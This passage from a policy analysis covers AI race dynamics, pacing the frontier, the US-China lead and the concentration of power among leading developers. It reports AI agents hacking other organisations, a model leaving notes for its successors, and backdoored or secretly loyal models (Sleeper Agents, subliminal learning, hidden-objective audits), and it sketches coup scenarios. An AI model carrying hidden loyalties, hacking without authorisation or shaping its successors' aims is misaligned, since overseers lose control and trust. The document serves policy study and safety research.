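Half is the right figure if the new model would double the speed of research, because while it waits, the team works at half the speed it could have reached. If the new model would speed up research by only 10%, each wait would use up about seven days of the lead, and a four-month lead would be long enough for 17 waits.

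If each generation takes 150 days of full-speed work, the lead runs out after nine months in the first row and after more than three and a half years in the last. A leader could therefore follow Amodei's rule for some time without falling behind, but not indefinitely. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted uses up much less of the lead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses six generations as an example. Over those six, the waits add up to 84 days even if all progress stops during them, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate.

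Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research, but he thinks American companies have a shorter lead than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

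A longer lead would make Amodei's plan easier to carry out. Anthropic argued in a policy paper in May that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding such beliefs on faith and ignoring evidence against them. The leaks in export controls are one reason to doubt that the United States can get so long a lead.

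### Does the follower need the leader?

The table assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's, but a rival can benefit from the leader's work. It can ask the leader's model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called "distillation". It can also hear about methods that work, buy training data months later at a lower price, or steal a finished model's weights. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy.

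The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to measure the effect. According to ChinaTalk, its estimate has three steps:

1. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese companies.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 months of this for the Chinese companies, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

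The third step relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments DeepSeek published. It also fits less well if the American lead is actually nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates. In that case, either copying shortens the lead by only about four months, or the lead would be longer than 13 months without copying.

If copying the leader's models moves a follower ahead by about six months, slowing the leader also slows the follower. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for something new to copy, and the gap might stay about the same. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve or even widen the American lead. It thinks limits on computing or on automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. *America First*, an essay on coordinating American developers, argues that slowing them would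 probably also slow open-weight models from the rest of the world.

Theft also ties a rival's progress to the leader's, because a rival that steals the leader's weights catches up overnight but can't steal a better model than the leader has. Parrack (2026) therefore calls the American lead illusory while the companies can't protect their weights and research secrets from foreign governments (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). Time spent on security could protect more of the lead than it uses up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft.

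A drawback of better protection against copying is that it makes the follower more independent. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new safeguards cut the data copiers obtain by 90–99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Most tools for editing files and running tests work on the customer's own computer, so a copier can record what the model does even when its reasoning is hidden.

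If the safeguards worked perfectly and the American lead grew to 13 months, it would cover ten 75-day waits at half speed. If copying continued and the lead were only seven months, but half of every delay passed on to the follower, the lead would cover 11 such waits. So a short lead over a rival that depends on copying can cover as many waits as a much longer lead over an independent one.

A waiting period that doesn't apply to customers can even help the follower. A Chinese developer could buy access to the new model through a reseller and use it for AI research before the model's American maker is allowed to.

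### A lead in computing

Parrack argues that the main American advantage is computing power, which measuring the lead in months doesn't capture. By his estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models.

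If he is right, an American company that had used up its whole lead could still keep pace with its Chinese rival while working at just over half its full speed. This would take less than a third of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI systems as China in its economy and armed forces, even if Chinese models were just as good.

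The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much additional chips speed up research. China could also pool its computing in one project, or buy and smuggle more chips during the slowdown. If it is dangerous for both countries to have equally capable models, for example because both could then automate their research, a large stock of computing would not remove that danger.

Parrack also points out that racing wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks to forced pauses and cancelled a release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. Pacing would then slow developers less than the table suggests, though nobody can yet say by how much.

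### Would China slow down, and is it less careful?

China's reaction to American restraint is even harder to predict than the reactions of the rival companies in Gan's model. According to another Brookings analysis, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout industry, health care, research and public services rather than build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American idea of a race may rest on a misreading of China's priorities. If so, an American slowdown would not make China speed up, but it would also give China little reason to slow down. Individual Chinese companies may want to build AGI even if their government does not. DeepSeek, for instance, has said that AGI is its goal.

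It's also not clear that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. All three leading American companies had models that broke into other organisations in 2026. Chinese companies release models quickly, which suggests that they test them for less time but also means that they use fewer powerful models in secret. Some Chinese companies release open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

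China's rules are in one way stricter than American law. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment is largely about content, including political content. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that lists loss of control over AI among the risks, but the framework has no penalties.

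Some people worry more about who builds very capable AI first than about how careful the developer is. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he would probably object even to a careful Chinese developer if its success gave the Chinese government great power. But someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would probably prefer a careful Chinese developer to a reckless American one.

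### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a careful "baseline" approach and an accelerated one. They assume that one of the two is certain to build AGI. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both lose the same amount, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

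Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries accelerate, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 70%. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
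| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It is careful and the other accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although they would get 60 if both were careful.

With a cost of 30, a country does best to be careful if it expects the other to be careful. It still does best to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Each government now needs to trust the other, but neither gains by cheating. Acceleration tempts a country only if:

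increase in the chance of being first × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. A government can therefore make agreement easier by reducing what the winner gains over the loser, or by persuading the other side that the danger is greater than it thought.

In a second version, the countries keep working until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose there is a 90% chance each year that nobody builds AGI, the shared cost is 10, and each country has to stick to its first choice. Both can then remain careful if care earns each of them at least 0.67 a year more than accelerating alone would. Accidents could produce such a difference, as Parrack's argument about setbacks suggests. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat works best when AGI is a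 long way off, because there is more time to punish cheating, but it requires a way to detect cheating.

Restraint by a single country looks pointless because of the assumption that the catastrophe does the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already accelerating cannot reduce the danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint does lower the risk. If a second accelerating country added more than 16 to the harm in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival accelerated.

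Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two governments agree on the size of the danger. In reality, a country that puts the danger at 30 may face one that puts it at 10 and accelerates anyway.

### Should democracies race ahead?

In a 2024 essay, Amodei described the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, "scale quickly" and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The lead would give it military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

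Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, answers that this would be a "suicide race". Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues as follows:

1. If the West races for AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
3. Whoever finishes first will therefore probably lose control of it, and everybody will lose.

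He proposes that each country allow "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, if it meets national safety standards. A company could build AGI only after proving that it was safe enough with numbers. Regulators already ask for such figures for nuclear reactors, and he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown below 0.0001% a year. Each country would adopt the standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow.

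RAND's model helps show where Tegmark and Amodei disagree. Tegmark thinks even the careful approach leads to disaster, because nobody knows how to control AGI. The model doesn't include that danger in the careful approach, so in his view it offers countries the wrong choice. Amodei believes that developers can learn to build AGI safely, and that coming second to an authoritarian state would be very bad, perhaps much worse than the 20 in the example. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay also thought the disagreement turned on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

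Tegmark's argument depends mostly on its second step. He supports that step by citing slow progress in control research and challenging companies to publish a working plan, but the lack of a plan in 2024 doesn't prove that nobody will find one in time. His category of tool AI is also hard to apply to today's models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from ordinary work on a commercial technology, yet OpenAI did not control them.

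Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead and to keep chips from China, but he now wants them to use part of their lead for safety. Tegmark's first step still applies to that plan, though less strongly. If China sees American pacing as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, it may try harder to catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-owned Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

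### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement that covered both countries would remove most of the problem. Before the two governments met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty. It still urged them to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and ways to moderate the speed of development.

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

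Kumari lists the agreements Amodei thinks possible, starting with the easiest. The two countries could ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models for severe risks, set up a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder, because a country could gain a lot by secretly breaking it. He argues that any agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

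IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare methods of verification. This could be worth doing before either government is ready to slow down, since training inspectors and developing technical checks take time. There is some interest in China, where an analysis from Fudan University discusses a proposal for frontier laboratories in several countries to pause together and concludes that it would need both the United States and China. For now, Washington also lacks the political will, because Trump has rejected a slowdown.

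### When American factories had to cut pollution

Researchers have measured displacement better in other industries than in AI. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied American multinational companies between 1966 and 1999. Amendments to the Clean Air Act restricted some companies' factories much more than others, so she could compare the two groups. The heavily restricted companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but they did not favour developing countries, where rules were often weaker.

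So some of the work moved, but most of it did not. Even when the average effect is small, the harm in some places can be serious. In 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that lead pollution fell sharply near the American plants while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Babies' health at birth then worsened within two miles of Mexican recycling plants, compared with areas slightly further away.

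Used batteries are easy to move by lorry, but an American AI company would find it much harder to move its data centres, chips and researchers abroad, and export controls could stop it from taking the chips to some countries. Displacement in AI is therefore more likely to happen through existing rivals overtaking the companies bound by the rules. This could matter more than a factory moving abroad. A 9% increase in foreign output leaves most of an industry where it was, but a rival that gets slightly ahead in AI might gain a lasting advantage.

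### Work that moves out of sight

A rule that delays only public releases can also move work within a company, because the developer can keep using its unreleased models for research. *America First* notes that slower releases need not slow progress inside the companies much. Suppose a company builds a new generation every five months and must hold each one back for six. By the time customers get a model, its successor has been in use inside the company for a month.

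The AI industry would then look slower to the public than it was, and outside researchers couldn't find faults in the newest models. The release delays that best preserve the American lead over China also do the least to slow research. Limits on internal use address this problem, though they are harder to check from outside. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has paused some releases and delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

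### Chips that pile up during a pause

Factories can keep making chips during a pause in AI training. When the pause ends, developers can resume with much more computing power than they had before, and progress may be unusually fast for a while. People who study AI policy call this a "hardware overhang".

Gan assumes that the supply of computing doubles every six months. IFP estimates that 16 times as much computing, or four doublings, is worth 13 months of progress, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. After a six-month pause, developers would have twice the computing and could quickly make up about 3.25 months, so the pause would delay AI by less than three months. A 12-month pause would allow two doublings and delay AI by about 5.5 months.

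This is only a rough guide, because IFP's figure compares different companies at one moment, not the same company before and after a pause. Developers that earn less during a pause might also buy fewer chips. In the kind of slowdown Parrack recommends, companies would keep using new chips to serve customers, though they could still switch them to training later.

The speed of the catch-up may matter more than the lost delay. Developers would normally take several smaller steps over those three months and could notice problems along the way. After a pause, they might take them all in one large training run. A government could prevent this by limiting the computing used in each run and raising the limit gradually, instead of lifting all restrictions at once. But China's stock of chips would also grow during the pause, and a rival outside the rule could use its new chips immediately.

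## How the first developers could control later ones

A policy that keeps careful developers ahead of less careful ones also creates a danger, because a developer that leads for long enough may be able to decide who builds very capable AI after it, and how. It could extend its lead, buy up chips, hire away staff, shape the law, act directly against rivals, or build systems that pass its aims on to later systems. A careful developer might use this power to stop a reckless one, but an ambitious executive or president could use it to escape everyone else's control.

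### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency, which he calls a singleton, can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could form a singleton. As Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the argument, the project would first need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. It could get one in four steps:

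1. Several projects work on similar AI, and the leader is a few months to a few years ahead, as in some past technology races.
2. AI becomes good enough to improve itself, and the leader's progress speeds up sharply.
3. The leader reaches far greater ability than any human while the second project is still well behind, even if the second project's own progress has begun to speed up.
4. The leader uses its superiority to stop everyone else.

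Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same post that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it normally gains most by selling what it has. He estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers possible but unlikely.

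Budgets have grown since then. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate, so a 250-fold jump would give it the $10 trillion of effective resources that Christiano's figures imply. Anthropic staff polled by METR estimated their own gain from AI at about 12-fold, and the company as a whole has sped up by much less.

A reader replied to Christiano that a project might have to overpower only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse. The early history of atomic weapons gives his view some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it had few at first, chose not to attack, and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

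However, a company could control later AI developers without dominating the world. It would only have to outdo or obstruct a handful of rivals, and a government that took its side could ban them.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a few people could use AI to take over a country from the inside. Those people might be a company's leaders, military officers or a head of state. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and coups can fail because too many of them refuse. If AI can do their work, their refusal no longer matters so much. The paper describes three risk factors:

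- AI systems could be loyal to one person. For instance, a president might replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey the president even when an order is illegal.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A model might appear to follow the law while serving whoever tampered with its training, and it could build the same loyalty into the systems it helps to develop.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. They could then plan, hack, persuade and design weapons with abilities that nobody else could match or see.

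Secret loyalties in AI models are especially important for a coup by a company, because a chief executive does not command an army. If the company's models write much of a country's military software, they could pass a hidden loyalty on to military systems without any soldier joining the plot. A group that took over the United States could then decide, by law or by force, who builds AI there.

Plotters would face practical obstacles. Armed forces buy and test equipment slowly, and AI agents still make mistakes that could expose a plot. The plotters would also have to trust their AI with weapons and money while few other people were watching it, which would make it easier for an AI with aims of its own to take over from them.

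Competition between developers makes it harder for any one company to control a government, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that says no, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI claimed that its contract had limits similar to Anthropic's, so this case doesn't show that a supplier would have accepted an illegal order.

### Does a lead grow by itself?

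If AI speeds up research equally for two developers, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but the gap in ability between them grows. The table measures this gap as the time developers would have needed to close it at the old pace.

| Speed of research | Gap with a four-month lead | Gap with an eight-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 months | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 16 days |
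| 10 times as fast | 3 years and 4 months | 80 days |
| 100 times as fast | 33 years | 2 years and 2 months |

A developer with a lead of a few days gains power over its rivals only if research becomes enormously faster. If the lead is several months, a tenfold speed-up might be enough.

The lead measured in months also grows if the leader has an advantage the follower can't get by waiting, such as more chips. If the leader needs 12 months for the next stage and the follower needs 18, a four-month lead becomes ten months. Copying, published research and employees who change jobs shorten the lead. So does selling the model, because rivals can use it in their own work. Grace adds that until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which should therefore be advancing at a similar speed.

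The evidence from 2026 fits an early stage of this process. METR attributed most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal almost eight months of progress at the old pace. A lead of that size would help a company commercially, but it would not come close to giving it control over its competitors.

No company has publicly pulled away from the others, either. If one developer's lead were already growing quickly, the same company should have stayed on top, but the top position was still changing hands in November.

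But rankings would be slow to reveal such a lead, because a developer that wanted to exploit it could keep its best model for internal use. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI's stronger, unreleased model compares with whatever Anthropic and Google have not released. An evaluator with access to several companies' internal models could measure the gap between them every few months. It would be better to give the results to officials than to publish them, because developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model take less care when they know a race is close.

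### Chips, staff and money

A leader could also make it harder for others to enter the race. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 90 times as much on computing and infrastructure as it did in an average quarter of 2023, so a newcomer now has to find far more money than Anthropic did. Chip factories can't quickly increase their output, so if a few developers reserve most of the chips for years ahead, few will be left for anyone else.

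A developer could shut out its rivals this way only if suppliers were willing to depend on it. Chip makers have good reason to keep several large customers, because a single buyer could dictate the price. Google designs its own AI chips, so it would not need to buy from a supplier that had agreed to sell only to a rival. Competition authorities could challenge an exclusive contract, though they might not do so before the race was over.

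Staff are harder to keep than chips, because California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to work for a competitor. High pay, and shares that employees receive only after several years, can still persuade them to stay. Investors may prefer to back several developers until one looks certain to win. They could then quickly move their money to that developer and so cause it to win.

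A government has more power over chips than any company does. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence. A president might use it to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be legally contested, but it would not require a new law or the purchase of any AI company.

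### Rules that freeze the order of the race

Early developers know more about AI than most officials do, and their own tests and safety frameworks are the natural templates for a law. This gives them influence over what later developers must do, even without the deliberate regulatory capture that critics suspect.

The type of rule affects who benefits. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. An equal waiting period for everyone leaves the order roughly as it was. If a government gave each company a computing allowance in proportion to the chips it already owned, it would write the leader's advantage into law. A safety test could do the same by accident if it were designed for one way of building AI and a newcomer used another.

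Legislators can guard against this by giving such rules an end date and letting developers prove safety in more than one way. Early developers also don't always get the laws they want, as Anthropic found with its October draft.

### Watching, outselling and attacking rivals

A developer with much better AI could use it against its competitors. The mildest method is to sell a better product and spend the income on more chips. It could also cut prices below cost until weaker rivals gave up, although competition law restricts this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. A leader could go further and refuse to sell its best model to other AI companies.

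A company would need more outside help with monitoring. AI systems could search purchase records, satellite images and electricity records for signs of a secret training run. The company could gather some of this information itself, but it would need a government to inspect a data centre or order one to close.

Disabling a rival by hacking is a crime in the United States and most other countries. The July break-in showed that AI agents can hack without a person directing them, but also that the victim may notice. To stop a frontier developer, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the developer's models, including offline copies, and then prevent it from training new ones. If the victim were only a few weeks behind, its AI would be nearly as good at defending as the attacker's was at breaking in.

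This route therefore needs a very large gap in ability, and probably a state that would protect the attacker. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to plan how it would use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and, if it proves impossible, would give up the aim and turn to diplomacy.

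### Systems that shape their successors

The least visible way for the first developers to control later ones is through the models themselves. AI systems already write code, prepare training data and run tests for the next generation, so someone who controlled an early system's aims could influence many later systems without working on them directly.

A designer can hide a behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained models to stop a similar bad behaviour, some instead learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The same method could in principle make a model favour its owner when a prompt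 contained a particular phrase, though the experiment did not involve loyalty to a person.

A trait can also pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed any lists that broke the required format and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way.

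The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different original models. It therefore threatens a developer's own later models more than its rivals'. It could still spread between companies if many built on the same open-weight model, as small developers often do. A rival that copies a leader's answers may also pick up habits visible in those answers, whatever model it started from.

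The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its future versions are a more direct example, but notes are much easier to find and delete than a pattern in millions of numbers. Nobody has shown that a production model has changed a successor's aims.

Developers can make the problem less likely by using data from people and from unrelated models, and by not letting one model both write the training material and grade the result. They can also test a new model before it works on the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives them some time for this testing, but testers might miss a hidden loyalty if they don't know what triggers it.

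### The case for a careful leader with power

Some people think a first developer with power over later ones could make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), compares developers to people racing across a minefield where one mistake would kill everyone. He says cautious developers must move slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves, but fast enough that together they can "contain" the incautious ones.

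Cautious developers could contain later ones by persuading them with clear evidence of danger, keeping dangerous methods secret, or helping governments find and stop reckless projects. They could also use safe AI to repair software and improve defences everywhere, so that a dangerous system built later would find fewer weaknesses. Some of these measures involve no coercion. But Karnofsky thinks governments might have to take drastic action on limited information in an emergency, and the methods he mentions for enforcing limits abroad include cyberwarfare and military attack.

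His argument depends on the number of developers that will eventually be able to build dangerous AI. Even if making a system safe took only about 10% more effort, one of them might not do it. Suppose five later developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 41%. If a careful leader could reduce each developer's risk to 2%, that chance would fall to about 10%.

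The leader brings a risk of its own, because its AI might fail or its managers might abuse their power. If that would be as bad as a catastrophe caused by another developer, the leader is worth having in this example only if its own risk is below about 35%. People who trust the leader will readily believe that it is, but those who expect unchecked power to corrupt almost anybody won't.

The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is to leave the later developers alone. An elected government or several countries acting together could try to contain them instead. Governments would probably be slower than a company, but voters and courts would have some control over them. Karnofsky hopes that voluntary limits will turn into regulation and enforceable treaties, so he does not want a company to contain later developers alone.

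### Who would check the careful leader?

Karnofsky recognises the weakness in relying on a developer's own judgement. It is hard for a developer to know how safe its system is, how dangerous the others are and how soon they will be ready, so it could easily conclude that its own is safer and should go ahead. All the leading developers could reason this way at once. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that the argument would favour. This gives outsiders another reason to want someone else to decide which developer counts as careful, though it doesn't make him wrong.

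Close rivals act as a check on the leading developer, but it would remove that check by containing them. Its staff could still object if they knew what its leaders were doing and did not fear dismissal. Embedded evaluators could report abuses, as long as the developer needed goodwill enough to keep giving them access.

A company's board is supposed to provide a more permanent check. At Anthropic, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the staff agree. OpenAI accepted a more elaborate arrangement in October 2025, when it became a more conventional business. A charitable foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, which Delaware's attorney general endorsed, describes the structure.

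The memorandum leaves the foundation in control of the company. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine have to weigh the foundation's mission of benefiting humanity against the company's duties to investors. Paul Christiano, who objected to Bostrom's argument in 2014, is one of the two who sit only on the foundation's board. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding such a director.

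The overlap doesn't prove that the directors put profit first, and a director who knows the company well can ask better questions than an outsider who attends a few meetings a year. But the arrangement would be weakest in a struggle over who controlled very capable AI, because the same nine people would have to judge their own decisions.

### Easier to supervise, easier to capture

Three developers are easier to supervise than 30. A regulator can place experts in each company and learn how it works, and fewer companies have to sign an agreement to slow down. But having so few developers also makes it easier for a company, faction or government to take control of the technology, because there are far fewer people to persuade or replace.

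Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the US government regardless of how many developers there are, but notes that the government has limited attention and only one president. With fewer developers, each would become more closely tied to the government, and developers and the government would be less able to check each other. The leaders of a single Western project could also install secret loyalties more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

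The number of developers may matter less than how well someone inspects them. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of hiding a loyalty in its models, and each rival has a 30% chance of finding it. The inspector in the last column has full access and finds 80% of the hidden loyalties that rivals miss.

| Developers | Undetected loyalties expected without an inspector | With an inspector |
|---|---|---|
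| One | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Five | 0.024 | 0.005 |

With five developers, more people might hide a loyalty in a model, but more people might also find it, and on these figures the two effects almost cancel out. Each hidden loyalty would do less damage, though, because customers could switch to four other models. Having an inspector makes a much bigger difference than the number of developers. But a plotter who won over the inspector could undo most of that benefit in every company at once, so two inspectors who answer to different authorities would be safer.

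The 30% is probably too generous to the rivals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only question the model, as a customer can, and a competitor normally has no more access than that.

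### Which safeguards exist

Most of the safeguards that people have proposed against concentrated power are promises or experiments. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | What exists | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk for California, and for New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Yes, but the laws don't require a developer to list who uses its best models |
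| Rules on whom a model obeys | Documents that developers publish about their models' intended behaviour | No |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Research, and a pilot project on related faults at OpenAI | No |
| Divided authority | OpenAI's memorandum with California; Anthropic's trust; the White House Accord's board committees | The memorandum is a signed agreement with the state; Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust, and the accord is voluntary |
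| Shared access | Developers' own decisions to sell or publish models | No |
| A promise to stop competing and assist | OpenAI's 2018 charter | No |

#### Disclosure and obedience

The reports that the state laws require would do little to reveal a coup in preparation. The laws define a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a developer might have nothing to report if two executives kept its best model for themselves. A more useful report would cover who can use each unreleased model, what they use it for and how much computing power they use. It could go to a legislative committee as well as the executive branch, in case the executive branch were involved in the coup.

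Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. But it should not resist if people with proper authority want to stop or retrain it, so that a refusal doesn't turn into a struggle for control. However, whoever can retrain the model could remove its objections. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main general-use models, and some specialised models follow other rules.

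For testing, developers also keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI used one when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra. A company could restrict its own use of such a version by requiring two people from different departments to approve each use, and by keeping a record that neither of them could delete.

#### Checks on models and on their owners

A model that secretly served OpenAI's own leaders might pass Apollo's checks for subversion, because it would be obeying people inside the company. An auditor would have to check whether the model had been trained to give anybody special treatment, and would need records of who had changed the training data and why. The developer would also have to let the auditor examine its most senior people, and it has less reason to allow that than to allow a search for faults in a model.

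Authority inside OpenAI is more formally divided. Under the arrangement with the state, the foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. But blocking a release would not stop someone inside the company from using the model. To do that, the committee would need to know about internal use and have the power to end it.

Forethought suggests limits on what a single project could do with its power, such as forbidding it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. It also suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Lawmakers could apply the same limits to private developers, but this would be controversial in the United States, where companies have a constitutional right to take part in politics.

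#### Sharing the technology

OpenAI wants to counter concentrated power by spreading AI technology. OpenAI (2026) puts "democratization" first among the five principles behind its policy work. According to Euronews (2026), Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition helps prevent concentration of power.

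Wide access to AI lets more people defend themselves and check what the powerful are doing. It also lets more people misuse AI, which is why Anthropic and the US government restricted models with strong hacking abilities in 2026. A developer could give such a model to a limited but varied group, including courts, legislators from several parties and independent auditors. Sharing protects against exclusive access only if the group gets roughly what the developer's own staff have. Customers who receive a model six months late could do little to check a company that was already using its successor.

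#### The promise to step aside

OpenAI's charter promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

If a leading developer kept such a promise, the winner would not have to fear a close rival and could take more time over safety. But the winner would also gain the help of its strongest competitor, so the promise would reduce the danger of racing while concentrating power further. To make this safer, the companies could agree in advance that any project they join must accept outside inspectors, share its models and give the assisting company a seat on its board.

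Nobody could have forced OpenAI to keep its promise to step aside for a competitor, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions were met. Euronews reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI instead acknowledges that it is a much larger force in the world than it used to be. By then, keeping the promise would also have meant asking OpenAI's investors to accept that Anthropic or Google deserved to win.
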